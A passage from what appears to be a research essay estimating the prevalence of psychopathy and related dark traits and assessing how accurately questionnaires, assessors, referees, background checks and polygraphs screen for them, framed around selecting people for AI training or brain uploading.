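
A fairly small difference in average scores can produce the gap between men (7.9%) and women (2.9%) in the meta-analysis. If both sexes take the same test with the same cut-off and their scores are equally spread out, a difference of about half a standard deviation is enough.

The gap between men and women may not exist everywhere. Only a few of the pooled studies reported results for men and women separately, and the Spanish study found no significant difference under any of its six definitions. But prison research, like the meta-analysis, has found higher rates among men, with typical rates of 15% to 25% for male prisoners and 10% to 12% for female prisoners. In the large American survey, men were also about three times as likely as women to have ASPD.

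Men probably score higher on average, but sex is a weak predictor of whether someone is dangerous. According to the meta-analysis, 92% of men are not psychopaths, while about one in 35 women is.

The evidence on occupations is more mixed. The meta-analysis describes an online survey in which the psychologist Kevin Dutton gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 5,400 people and asked about their jobs. The ten British occupations with the highest average scores included chief executives, lawyers, salespeople and surgeons, but also priests and civil servants. The ten with the lowest included nurses, therapists, teachers, charity workers and doctors other than surgeons. The survey compared average scores, so it does not show what share of people in any occupation are psychopaths.

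By contrast, a survey in Portugal found that people in less qualified jobs had higher total psychopathy scores and people of high status had lower ones. Pinto, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Psychopathy in Community*, had expected the reverse. The sample was small and not very typical, with 245 volunteers who were mostly women and averaged 29 years old. Only 18 of them were of high status, so it is weak evidence about executives. But it does count against the idea that psychopathy rises steadily with social status.

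Politicians may differ from other people too. On a six-item questionnaire for the Dark Factor (D), candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students, on a scale from 1 to 5. The candidates had reason to make themselves look good, so the true gap could be larger.

Occupations probably differ in how psychopathic their members are, but nobody has good figures for how much. The pooled rates of 12.9% for organisations and 1.9% for community adults would imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations if the studies had used the same test and cut-off. They didn't, so the real gap could be much smaller. Half a standard deviation seems a reasonable guess for a group that attracts psychopathic people.

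### Narcissism

The figures for narcissistic personality disorder have a similar problem. Stinson, Dawson and colleagues (2008) interviewed 34,653 American adults face to face for *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder* and found a rate of 6.2%. The diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, such as grandiosity, a need for admiration and a lack of empathy, but the survey required only one of those symptoms to have caused the person distress or problems.

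The rate in the same survey falls to 1.0% if each symptom counts only when it caused distress or problems. Pooling surveys from several countries gives a rate of 1.9%, with an interval of 0.1% to 5.6%, but the pooled estimate uses the strict 1.0% figure for its largest sample.

The strict rule makes sense for deciding who needs treatment, but it is less suitable for deciding whom an AI system should learn from. It depends on whether people told interviewers that a symptom had ever troubled them or caused problems at work or with other people. Someone who exploits others and is happy with the results might say no, and so not be counted.

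The looser rule has a different fault, since it includes people who mostly want admiration and don't want to hurt anyone. Adding the 6.2% to a figure for psychopathy would also be wrong, because it would count some people twice.

### Answers to single questions

Some of the most alarming numbers come from surveys about D, including a 16-item version of the questionnaire that more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered. Nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked got two. Nearly 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

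Responses to the item about hell do not show that one person in six is a sadist. The item is about "some people", and a respondent could be thinking of a man who abused her as a child, or of a dictator. Another might not believe in hell and read the question as a figurative way of asking whether he hates anyone. Wanting someone to suffer is also very different from making them suffer, and even more different from enjoying it.

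Careless answers are another problem. Two of the five possible answers count as agreement, so if 5% of people tick boxes at random, about 2% of the sample will agree without meaning it. That hardly affects a figure of 17%, but for a trait that only 1% of people have, the false agreements could outnumber the real ones. Other errors make the figures too low, since people who do want others to suffer may not admit it.

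Even so, these answers are evidence that the wish to hurt particular people is common, and that not only psychopaths would pay for it. This matters for AI systems because a person who is kind to almost everyone may still be vindictive towards an enemy.

Combining many answers gives a better idea of how many people have a lasting disposition. On the 16-item questionnaire, someone who agrees with every "dark" statement and disagrees with every kind one averages 4 out of 5. About 3% of the people who have taken the survey on the D researchers' website score at least that high. More than two million people have taken a version of it there, but they chose to take it and may be unusually curious about their own dark side, so the share in the general population could be higher or lower.

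### A range for later calculations

For ordinary adults, a reasonable range is 1% to 5%.

The bottom of the range is close to the 1.2% that the meta-analysis found with the PCL-R and its short version. The British and Spanish studies would support going lower, to about 0.5%. However, the PCL-R and the Spanish rule probably miss some people who are callous but self-controlled, and those people could be dangerous for AI to learn from.

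The range extends a little above the pooled 4.5% and includes the 1.9% for community adults, the 3% with very high D scores and the 4.2% from the broadest Spanish definition. Estimates well above 5% come mainly from studies that used students, a few hundred workers or a loose definition of narcissism, none of which is a good basis for estimating how common dangerous people are in general.

The range should be higher for groups that attract psychopathic people, which might include volunteers for brain uploading. If a group's average level of psychopathic traits is half a standard deviation above the general population's, the share with a dangerous disposition rises from 1–5% to about 3–13%.

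## How accurate the tests are

One way to screen out the 1% to 5% of people who may have a dangerous disposition is to test candidates and reject those who score too high. The results can be wrong even for a candidate with no reason to lie, because assessors disagree with each other and a high score is only loosely connected with doing harm. The tests are even less accurate when candidates try to hide their traits.

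Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. A reliable test gives the same person about the same score each time, whoever gives it. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads ten kilos too low is reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of weight. An unreliable test can't be very valid, because its scores depend too much on things other than the person being tested, such as who the assessor is.

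### Agreement between assessors

To check the reliability of the PCL-R, researchers have two assessors score the same people. They then calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people assessed:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from assessors and other error)

If assessors always agree exactly, the ICC is 1. If scores have nothing to do with the person, it is 0.

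Agreement between assessors is high in research, where they usually have good training and the same information. Palo Alto University puts it at 0.86 to 0.94 for the total score.

Raters agree less in real cases. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, pooled 15 studies and got an ICC of 0.70. The average was 0.83 in Canada, 0.67 in Europe and 0.65 in the United States, where all the studies came from hearings about detaining sex offenders. Olver and his co-authors, who include the test's inventor, Robert Hare, who receives royalties from it, were defending the test against critics, so even its supporters accept that it is less reliable in practice.

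Scores used in Canadian courts aren't always this reliable. Edens, Cox and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*, found 102 cases in which the court heard at least two scores for the same person. The ICC was 0.59 overall and 0.46 in cases that did not involve sexual offences. The lowest ICC, 0.42, comes from Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity*, which compared 74 pairs of scores for psychiatric patients, with one score in each pair from a prison and the other from a hospital. Less than half the variation in those scores came from differences between the patients.

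An ICC can be turned into points on the test. The standard error of measurement is roughly how far one assessor's score tends to be from the average that a person would get from a great many assessors:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − ICC)

The PCL-R manual gives a standard error of 2.90 points, which is consistent with an ICC of about 0.87 and a standard deviation of about 8. With the same standard deviation and the ICC of 0.59 from the Canadian cases, the standard error is about 5.1 points. Suppose a man would average 35 points over many assessors, well above the usual cut-off of 30. If errors follow a bell curve, a single assessor would score him below the cut-off about 4% of the time with a standard error of 2.90 points, and about 16% of the time with one of 5.1.

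Some of the error comes from assessors who are consistently harsh or lenient. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* describes research on 14 assessors who scored 558 offenders. Differences between assessors accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores, according to Olver and colleagues, but only 20% among those with formal training in the test. Three of the 14 had no formal training, though their scores could affect whether someone stayed locked up.

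An AI project could avoid much of this error by training its assessors and using several for each candidate. If one assessor's scores have an ICC of 0.59, the average of three independent assessors' scores has an ICC of about 0.81.

Assessors may find it harder to agree on the traits that matter most. For hearings to detain sex offenders, *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings* reports an ICC of 0.60 for the PCL-R and 0.78 for the Static-99, which relies on fixed facts about an offender and needs no interview. The critics Olver and colleagues were answering say that assessors working for opposing sides disagree most about factor 1, the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy. This is plausible, since two assessors can look up the same conviction but have to judge for themselves whether a man's remorse is real.

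### The effect of who is paying

Averaging scores from several assessors does not remove a bias they all share. In one set of American hearings, prosecution experts gave offenders PCL-R scores 0.78 standard deviations higher than defence experts did, or about six points if the standard deviation is 8.

Lawyers can choose which scores a court hears, so the experts may not have been biased. Olver and colleagues quote a 1998 manual that advises Californian defence lawyers to try the PCL-R interview questions on the client privately. If the answers are damaging, the lawyer should keep experts away from the test, and if they look good, the lawyer might have an expert carry it out.

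An experiment ruled out this explanation by giving everyone the same files. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two common risk tests. They misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, according to the summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013).

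The effect doesn't always appear. Researchers found no sign of it in 36 Canadian cases about dangerous offenders, possibly because the courts had appointed many of the experts. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* reports no significant effect on experts' ratings in a German experiment on judging whether a witness was credible, although the experts working for the defence concentrated more on evidence against the witness.

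An assessor paid by an AI company to check its preferred candidates is in a similar position. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, so asking the assessor to be objective probably won't be enough. It would be safer not to tell assessors which candidates the company wants.

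### Questionnaires

The PCL-R suits prisons better than AI projects because it requires a long interview and a detailed file, and most volunteers have no criminal file. The 12-item short version used in the British household survey is more suitable. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* quotes the short version's manual, which recommends it outside forensic settings because assessors don't need the person's criminal record. But it still requires a trained interviewer, so a project with thousands of candidates would be tempted to use questionnaires.

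Questionnaires on dark traits are fairly reliable in the sense that answers to questions about the same trait tend to agree. *Assessment of the Dark Triad in the Prison Population* (Suevos-Rodríguez and Burgos-Benavides) pooled 12 studies of prisoners and found that this agreement, called internal consistency, was at least 0.70 for each of the three traits, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The results varied a lot between studies, and reliability depends on who takes the test, so the figure may not hold for volunteers.

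Internal consistency doesn't show that a questionnaire measures the right thing. Someone who wrongly believes he is kind will give consistent answers to ten questions about kindness. Questionnaires may also be unable to tell the dark traits apart, since questions about Machiavellianism and psychopathy share about 80% of their variance.

Total scores on questionnaires correlate only moderately with total scores on the PCL-R, usually at about 0.3 to 0.45. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.4, about 63% of the people who score above average on the questionnaire also score above average on the PCL-R, compared with 50% by chance.

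Questionnaires and assessors' ratings agree better on the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7. On the callous and manipulative side, some research has found that they share less than 3% of their variance, a correlation below about 0.17. A person can easily report having been in fights but may not know that other people find him cold.

When an interview and a questionnaire disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong. Assessors can check a person's answers against records, but the person knows about things that were never recorded. The questionnaires don't agree very well with one another either, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.79. A project that wants to avoid callous people should therefore not substitute a low questionnaire score for an interview.

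### Predicting harm

Even perfect agreement about who is psychopathic would be of little use unless psychopathic people were more harmful than others. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews), Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo found 33 meta-analyses and pooled results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. The correlation between psychopathy and various kinds of dangerous behaviour was 0.284 (95% interval 0.233 to 0.336).

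That is a difference of about 0.59 standard deviations between the average scores of dangerous people and other people. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen dangerous person will score higher than a randomly chosen other person about two-thirds of the time. This is usefully better than chance, and Gillespie and colleagues call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders. But the scores leave about 92% of the variation in dangerousness unexplained.

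The correlation depends on what counts as harm and how researchers measure psychopathy:

| Harm | Measure of psychopathy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by adult offenders and patients | PCL-R | 0.27 |
| Further sexual offences | PCL-R | 0.14 |
| Further offences of any kind by young offenders | Versions of the PCL | 0.24 |
| Physical violence against a partner | Mixed | 0.23 |
| Aggression in laboratory tests | Questionnaires | 0.23 |
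| Bullying by young people | Questionnaires | 0.28 |
| Aggression among people outside clinics and prisons | Questionnaires | 0.44 |

Questionnaires have a higher average correlation than assessors' ratings (0.335 compared with 0.210), but they aren't necessarily better tests. In many of the studies, the same people answered questions about both their personality and their aggression, so someone who likes to sound tough would score high on both. Assessors' ratings also come mostly from prisons and hospitals, where nearly everyone has a history of trouble, so people differ less from one another.

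Very little of this evidence concerns people who are neither offenders nor psychiatric patients. Of the 33 meta-analyses, 20 covered only those two groups and just two covered only people outside them. Both relied on questionnaires, and Gillespie and colleagues rated both as low in quality, along with 19 of the others.

The callous side of psychopathy (factor 1) is also a weaker predictor in offenders. In one of the meta-analyses, it had a correlation of 0.18 with further violent crime, compared with 0.26 for factor 2, partly because factor 2 counts past crimes, which are a good guide to future ones. In questionnaires on boldness, meanness and disinhibition, however, meanness had a correlation of 0.48 with aggression, about the same as disinhibition, while boldness had only 0.12. A project that screens for psychopathy should therefore look at scores for callousness or meanness separately,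 and not reject people for being bold.

Almost all of this research is about crime and aggression. In most of it, a manipulator who turns her colleagues against each other but never breaks a law would count as harmless. Nobody has good evidence on how well the tests predict what such people do.

### Screening 10,000 people

A test's usefulness also depends on how common the trait is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it passes. The residual rate is the share of people who have the trait among those who passed.

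Suppose 10,000 people take a test for dangerous dispositions that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a base rate of 1.2%, the rate found with the PCL-R and its short version, 120 of them have the trait. The test flags 96 of these people and passes the other 24. It also flags 988 of the 9,880 people without the trait and passes the other 8,892.

Altogether it flags 1,084 people, of whom only 96, or about 9%, have the trait. It passes 8,916 people, of whom 24 have the trait, so the residual rate is 0.27%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *p*:

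residual rate = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)p]

The table also uses the pooled rate for all adults, 4.5%, and the much less certain 12.9% for workers in organisations:

| Base rate | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Cases that pass | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1,084 | 96 | 24 | 0.27% |
| 4.5% | 1,315 | 360 | 90 | 1.04% |
| 12.9% | 1,903 | 1,032 | 258 | 3.2% |

A court deciding whether to keep a man in prison should care a great deal about whether the test flags people correctly, because a man flagged by mistake loses his freedom for nothing. An AI project won't use anyone the test flags. It should care most about how many dangerous people passed, because its AI system will learn from some of the people who did. If the base rate is 4.5% and a project picks ten people at random from those who passed, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has the trait.

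Who applies can matter as much as how good the test is. At a base rate of 12.9%, the residual rate is nearly three times the 1.2% that a project would get by picking ordinary people without testing them, if 1.2% is the right figure for ordinary people. Screening volunteers from a group that attracts dangerous people could therefore be worse than choosing ordinary people at random.

The 80% and 90% are assumptions. Nobody knows the true figures for callous people outside prison, because there is no perfect test to compare the others with. Questionnaires and assessors agree poorly about callousness, so 80% may well be too high for a questionnaire. With a sensitivity of 50% and a base rate of 4.5%, the residual rate would be about 2.6%, so screening would remove less than half of the risk.

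Tests do even worse at predicting particular acts. Among offenders in German-speaking countries, the PCL-R flags about 27% of those who go on to commit another violent crime and passes about 88% of those who don't. Passing the test therefore lowers the estimated odds of another violent crime by only about 17%. Much of the problem is that most violent criminals are not psychopaths, so even a perfect test for psychopathy would miss them.

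### A strict cut-off

A project can lower the residual rate with the same test by rejecting more people. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the trait. If the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. If the project lowers the cut-off until it rejects half of the people without the trait, the sensitivity rises to about 98%.

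With 10,000 candidates and a base rate of 4.5%, only about eight people with the trait would then pass, along with 4,775 without it. The trait's rate among those who pass would fall from 1.04% to 0.16%. The project would have rejected nearly 4,000 more people without the trait, but that hardly matters if it needs only ten people, because it would still have almost 5,000 to choose from.

A strict cut-off works well when a project needs few people and almost anyone decent will do, as might be true of the first upload. It is less practical when the project needs thousands of people, or someone with a rare skill. It could also exclude people who are blunt or unusual, and leave a group less varied than the public.

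The calculation is also too optimistic about people with the trait who score just like ordinary people, perhaps because they lie well or sincerely think they are kind. Suppose one in ten people with the trait are like this. At a base rate of 4.5%, that is 45 people in 10,000, and about half of them will pass the strict cut-off. The residual rate is then about 0.6%, nearly four times the 0.16% from the simpler calculation. An even stricter cut-off hardly helps, because it removes these people at the same rate as ordinary people. The project would need a different kind of test to catch some of them.

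### The cost to people who are turned away

Wrongly rejecting someone can harm that person badly, though it may do the project little harm. If the result leaked, it could end a career or a marriage, because people are frightened by the word "psychopath". At a base rate of 1.2%, about ten of every eleven people the test flags don't have the trait.

A strict cut-off increases the number of people wrongly rejected, but it should reduce the stigma for each of them. At that base rate, if a project rejects half of all ordinary candidates, only about 2% of the people it rejects have the trait, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone has it. The project can also give no diagnoses, tell unsuccessful candidates only that it chose other people, and delete their scores.

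Another objection, described by Althaus and Baumann, is that screening for traits is unfair discrimination because it judges people by innate characteristics they can't change, when they may have done nothing wrong. Someone who feels nothing when a friend cries but helps anyway might fail such a test, despite behaving better than many people who would pass.

Althaus and Baumann point out that employers and schools already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. This is a weak reply, because a common practice can still be unfair. Their comparison with security clearances is better. People seeking access to top-secret material may have to let investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and read their psychiatric records, and sometimes take a lie-detector test. Such checks would be outrageous for a shop job, but many people accept them when one bad choice could do enormous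 harm.

The comparison justifies strict screening for someone whose mind a project might copy a million times. The case is much weaker for someone who wants a few hours' paid work a week rating chatbot answers, because that person has more to lose from being turned away and much less influence over the result.

Some psychologists also object to applying statistics about groups to individuals. Olver and colleagues reply that weather forecasters and insurers do this all the time, and that a prediction can be useful without being certain. I think they are right about the statistics, but a candidate may still resent losing a role because of what other people with the same score have done. Olver and colleagues, like Gillespie and colleagues, say that nobody should make a life-or-death decision from a single test. Choosing whom AI should copy is less serious for the candidate, but there is still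 good reason to use more than one kind of evidence.

Althaus and Baumann warn that a government might falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths. They also imagine a regime that treats rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and uses genetic selection to breed them out. Whoever controls the screening for an AI project could similarly reject dissidents, so that the system learned only from obedient people.

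Olver and colleagues compare misuse of the PCL-R with the history of intelligence testing. North American authorities used IQ tests to justify sterilising children by force and deporting immigrants, but psychologists now use the same tests to find children who need extra help. They conclude that the right response to misuse is to set rules for how a test is used, rather than abandon it. The rules for IQ tests came only after children had been sterilised, so an AI project should have its own rules before it tests anyone. For example, it could publish its criteria, let rejected candidates appeal to an outside assessor, and forbid anyone to use the scores for another purpose.

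Althaus and Baumann hope that a test nobody could manipulate would measure people's intentions objectively, which might make false accusations harder and true ones easier. The PCL-R is far from manipulation-proof. Experts scored the same offenders differently depending on which side they believed was paying them, and a government can put much more pressure on an assessor than a lawyer can.

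## Screening people who want to pass

Most volunteers in personality research gain nothing by lying. A student who fills in a psychopathy questionnaire for class credit gets the same credit whatever the score. But a candidate for uploading who passes might gain a very long life and more power than any president, and even a rater who fails loses paid work. A test that works on students may therefore not work on an AI project's candidates.

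Some people are also more tempted to lie than others. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking psychopathy and Machiavellianism to a greater readiness to deceive people when the stakes are high. Suppose a questionnaire asks candidates whether they have ever enjoyed hurting someone. If a kind woman says yes because she once enjoyed humiliating a school bully, and a sadist lies and says no, the woman gets the worse score because she was honest.

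### Faking on questionnaires

Psychologists study faking by asking people to answer a questionnaire either honestly or as if they badly wanted a job, then comparing the scores. Walker, Double and colleagues (2022) pooled such experiments in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* and found that faking lowered psychopathy scores by 0.40 standard deviations. In the experiments that reported the two sides of psychopathy separately, scores fell by 0.56 on the callous side and 0.96 on the impulsive side.

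These shifts matter most near a cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that flags 4.5% of people when they answer honestly flags only about 1.8% when everyone's score falls by 0.40 standard deviations. About 60% of the people it should have flagged would pass.

The true problem is probably worse, because most people in these experiments had little to hide. Walker and MacCann (2024) tested 834 students in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*. Those who answered honestly averaged 1.66 on a callousness scale from 1 to 4, so those who faked couldn't score much lower. Someone whose honest score was 3.5 could drop about two points by answering like the average honest student.

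Some of the students rated themselves and others rated a friend. The table shows how far scores moved, in standard deviations, when the students imagined that they or the friend really wanted a job:

| Scale | Rating oneself | Rating a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | −0.30 | −0.86 |
| Egocentricity | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Narcissism, short questionnaire | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| Machiavellianism, short questionnaire | −0.62 | −0.71 |
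| Machiavellianism, long questionnaire | +1.42 | +0.62 |

The long Machiavellianism questionnaire includes statements about working hard and thinking ahead, which a job applicant would be glad to agree with. Faking can also raise narcissism scores. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 104 Serbians answered the same questions both honestly and as if applying for a job. As applicants, they scored lower on psychopathy and sadism, higher on narcissism, and the same on Machiavellianism. A project therefore can't correct for faking by adding a fixed number of points to everyone's score.

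When Walker and MacCann asked students to look bad instead, their callousness scores rose by about three standard deviations. The students evidently knew which answers sounded callous, and anyone who knows that can avoid giving them.

Test designers have tried to catch fakers with lie scales, which are sets of claims to virtue that almost no one could truthfully make, such as never having been rude. A candidate who makes too many of these claims looks suspicious, but a clever liar can make fewer. In the Serbian experiment, more Machiavellian people exaggerated their warmth less when faking, perhaps because they wanted to stay believable. *Psychopathic traits and experimentally induced deception in self-report assessment* reports that, among students told to fake a good impression on a different psychological questionnaire, those who succeeded had higher psychopathy scores.

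A low score on a lie scale isn't reassuring either. People high in psychopathy tend to claim fewer virtues than others, and *The inverse relation between psychopathy and faking good* (2014) attributes this to their real personalities. A callous person with nothing at stake may not care about looking nice.

Another idea is to make people choose between statements that sound about equally good or bad, so that they can't deny everything. This works fairly well for ordinary personality traits. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, a meta-analysis, found that scores on such tests rose by only 0.06 standard deviations overall when the stakes were high. But in *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad* (Young, 2018), people faked a test of dark traits in this format just as much as an ordinary questionnaire. It may be hard to find dark statements that sound equally bad to an employer,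 since candidates can easily tell, for example, that admitting to vanity is safer than admitting to cruelty.

### Interviewers and acquaintances

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but candidates can fake interviews too. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) found that the same people scored higher in simulated interviews when told to answer as applicants than when told to be honest. These were ordinary selection interviews, and an expert looking for callousness might do better, although Cleckley's patients made an excellent first impression on a psychiatrist.

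People who have known the candidate for years have seen more. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 studies that compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by others. The correlation was 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, it was higher when the observer knew the person better. The correlation for psychopathy was only 0.09 in a study where strangers rated 145 people on Facebook, but 0.57 in one where the raters were friends, relatives and partners.

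A correlation of 0.47 is too low to pick out individuals reliably. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, only about 22% of the people in the top 5% for psychopathy by self-rating are also in the top 5% when other people rate them.

These studies also can't show how well acquaintances detect a liar, because they use the person's own answers as the standard. If a man lies on the questionnaire and has deceived his wife in the same way, their ratings of him agree. If he lies on the questionnaire and his wife tells the truth, their ratings disagree and she looks like a poor judge.

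Acquaintances may also lie for the candidate. In Walker and MacCann's study, students lowered callousness scores by 0.86 standard deviations for a friend who wanted a job, but by only 0.30 for themselves. Part of the reason is that they rated friends slightly worse than themselves when answering honestly, which left more room for improvement. The result is still a reason not to let candidates choose their own referees. Althaus and Baumann add that a malevolent person may have charmed former colleagues, or may bribe or manipulate them.

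A project should therefore choose the referees itself and keep their answers confidential. Former subordinates seem especially useful, since a manipulator has less reason to charm people who have no power over him. Former partners know a great deal, but some will want revenge. The students who tried to make a friend look bad raised the friend's callousness score by 2.36 standard deviations, so one vengeful former partner could easily get a decent candidate rejected. Asking several people who don't know each other would help guard against both charm and revenge.

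### Background checks

Althaus and Baumann suggest that private investigators could look into a candidate's past, as intelligence agencies already do for somewhat similar purposes. An investigator can find lawsuits, unpaid debts or several employees who left in distress. A candidate can't change these things on the day of the test, which is a big advantage over a questionnaire.

But a check finds only what the candidate has done and failed to hide, so it can miss manipulators with good self-control and people who have never had the chance to do harm. A clean record is better evidence about someone who has had plenty of chances to abuse power, such as a prison governor, than about someone who has had none.

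The threat of a check may be useful in itself. In a mock selection process with 466 Canadian military trainees, a warning that assessors would contact references and use internal integrity checks reduced faking, while the other warnings made no difference.

### Tests with a hidden purpose

A performance test records what a person does instead of what they say about themselves. It should be harder to fake if the candidate doesn't know what it measures. For example, a project could ask candidates to mark each other's work, supposedly to test their attention to detail, and check whether they mark their rivals down unfairly.

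In *Towards the Non-Self-Reported Assessment of the Dark Traits 20 Years Later*, Rico-Bordera, Galán and colleagues (2025) found 189 studies describing more than 250 tools for measuring dark traits or related qualities without asking people about themselves. They recommend combining methods, but also call for more evidence that the tools are valid. Althaus and Baumann are more pessimistic. After what they call a cursory reading of the literature, they concluded that the few objective personality tests they found had low validity.

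A test's real purpose is also hard to keep secret. A candidate who knows that a project wants kind people may be kind to everyone in the building, including the receptionist. Once a few candidates have taken the test, they can tell others the secret or sell it. Hiding the purpose seems more promising for choosing a few people once than for screening thousands of raters every year.

### Brain and body measures

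Althaus and Baumann think that brain measures might be especially hard to manipulate. Screeners could show a candidate films of people or animals in pain and scan the candidate's brain for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. They say this would probably take substantial scientific progress, and that they haven't investigated it in detail.

Finding suitable people to calibrate the scanner on would be difficult. A scanner calibrated on diagnosed psychopaths might miss callous people with enough self-control to avoid a diagnosis. Brain studies also tend to be small, and their results often fail to replicate. Even with a working scanner, screeners would be judging people by their feelings rather than their behaviour.

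The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered possible replacements for the polygraph, the traditional lie detector, which records bodily changes such as heart rate. Some of these alternatives, which included brain measures, looked promising, but none had outperformed the polygraph. The report is more than twenty years old and concerns lying rather than callousness, but it shows that people have long hoped for a brain scan that would solve this problem.

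### A manipulation-proof test

Althaus and Baumann want "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, which a clever person can't easily game. One of their reasons is that a test everyone trusted would let people act together on their suspicions. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander.

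There is no test for dangerous dispositions that works on people who want to pass. Althaus and Baumann give several reasons, including that the research is difficult and expensive and that a ruthless negotiator can be good for a company. Most people probably also overestimate their ability to spot a bad character, so they see little need for a test.

A deeper problem, which more money might not solve, is how to check that a test catches people who hide their malevolence. Researchers would need a group of people they know to be hiding it, but the ones they know about are those who failed to hide it. Researchers could follow thousands of people for decades to see who turned out to be cruel once they gained power, but those who hid their malevolence best would still escape notice.

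### The polygraph

The US government has used polygraphs for years to look for spies among its own employees. The National Research Council worked out what to expect if 10,000 employees include 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90% of the time. This is better than the evidence supports. Examiners can then set the test to be sensitive or lenient:

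| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

The council called this an unacceptable choice because the sensitive setting flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches, and the lenient one misses most spies. The council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

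An AI project that needs only ten people could reasonably judge the same numbers differently, because it can reject 1,606 out of 10,000 and still have more than enough left. The sensitive setting lowers the share of spies from 1 in 1,000 among everyone tested to about 1 in 4,200 among those who pass.

The table is too optimistic, especially about people who have prepared. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy tested lies about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and laboratory volunteers have little to lose. People can deliberately alter everything the polygraph measures, and in some laboratory conditions they have beaten it this way. Truthful people may also react like liars if they are anxious or belong to a group that others look down on.

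A test for dangerous dispositions would be even harder. An employee knows whether he took a file home yesterday, but he may not know whether he would hurt people if nobody could stop him. If he sincerely believes he wouldn't, then saying so isn't a lie that a test could detect.

Polygraphs may still be useful as long as people believe they work. The council thought they could deter some dishonest applicants and persuade others to confess. But the same belief can make managers careless about other precautions. A project that announced it had scanned its candidates for evil might also be tempted to neglect other precautions.

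### People who handle nuclear weapons

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that control them and the material inside them. Even people training for these jobs need certification, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site about security-cleared work. They must meet, and keep meeting, high standards of mental stability, technical competence and reliability.

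The continuing requirement is probably the most useful part for AI projects to adopt, because it is much harder for a liar to fool the same colleagues every day for ten years than to be charming for an afternoon. It would work well for raters, whose employer can keep checking their work. It is less useful for choosing someone to upload, unless the project watches its candidates for years before copying anyone.

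But the programme's standards have little to do with malevolence, so a sadist who is calm, punctual and excellent at the technical work might meet them all. It is also hard to say how well the programme works, because nobody knows how many dangerous people it has missed or what they would have done.

Assessors who want to pass an inspection can distort a vetting system, just as candidates who want to pass a test can. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report from the US government's auditor, describes two reviews from 2014. They found that the military's reliability programmes were overly complex, and that inspections were so frequent and intrusive that nuclear units concentrated on passing them rather than making sure people were reliable. The military then simplified its guidance around nine essential elements of reliability and moved some Air Force administration to a central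 office.

### When more tests make things worse

If one test isn't good enough, adding more helps up to a point. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 450 of them (4.5%) have a dangerous disposition. One third of these, 150 people, are concealers who can pass any test. Each test catches 80% of the other 300 and passes 90% of the people without the disposition, as in the earlier examples. Assume the tests make independent errors and the project rejects anyone who fails even one.

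| Tests | Concealers left | Others with the trait left | People without the trait left | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 9,550 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 150 | 60 | 8,595 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7,736 | 2.05% |
| 3 | 150 | 2 | 6,962 | 2.14% |
| 5 | 150 | 0 | 5,639 | 2.6% |
| 11 | 150 | 0 | 2,997 | 4.8% |

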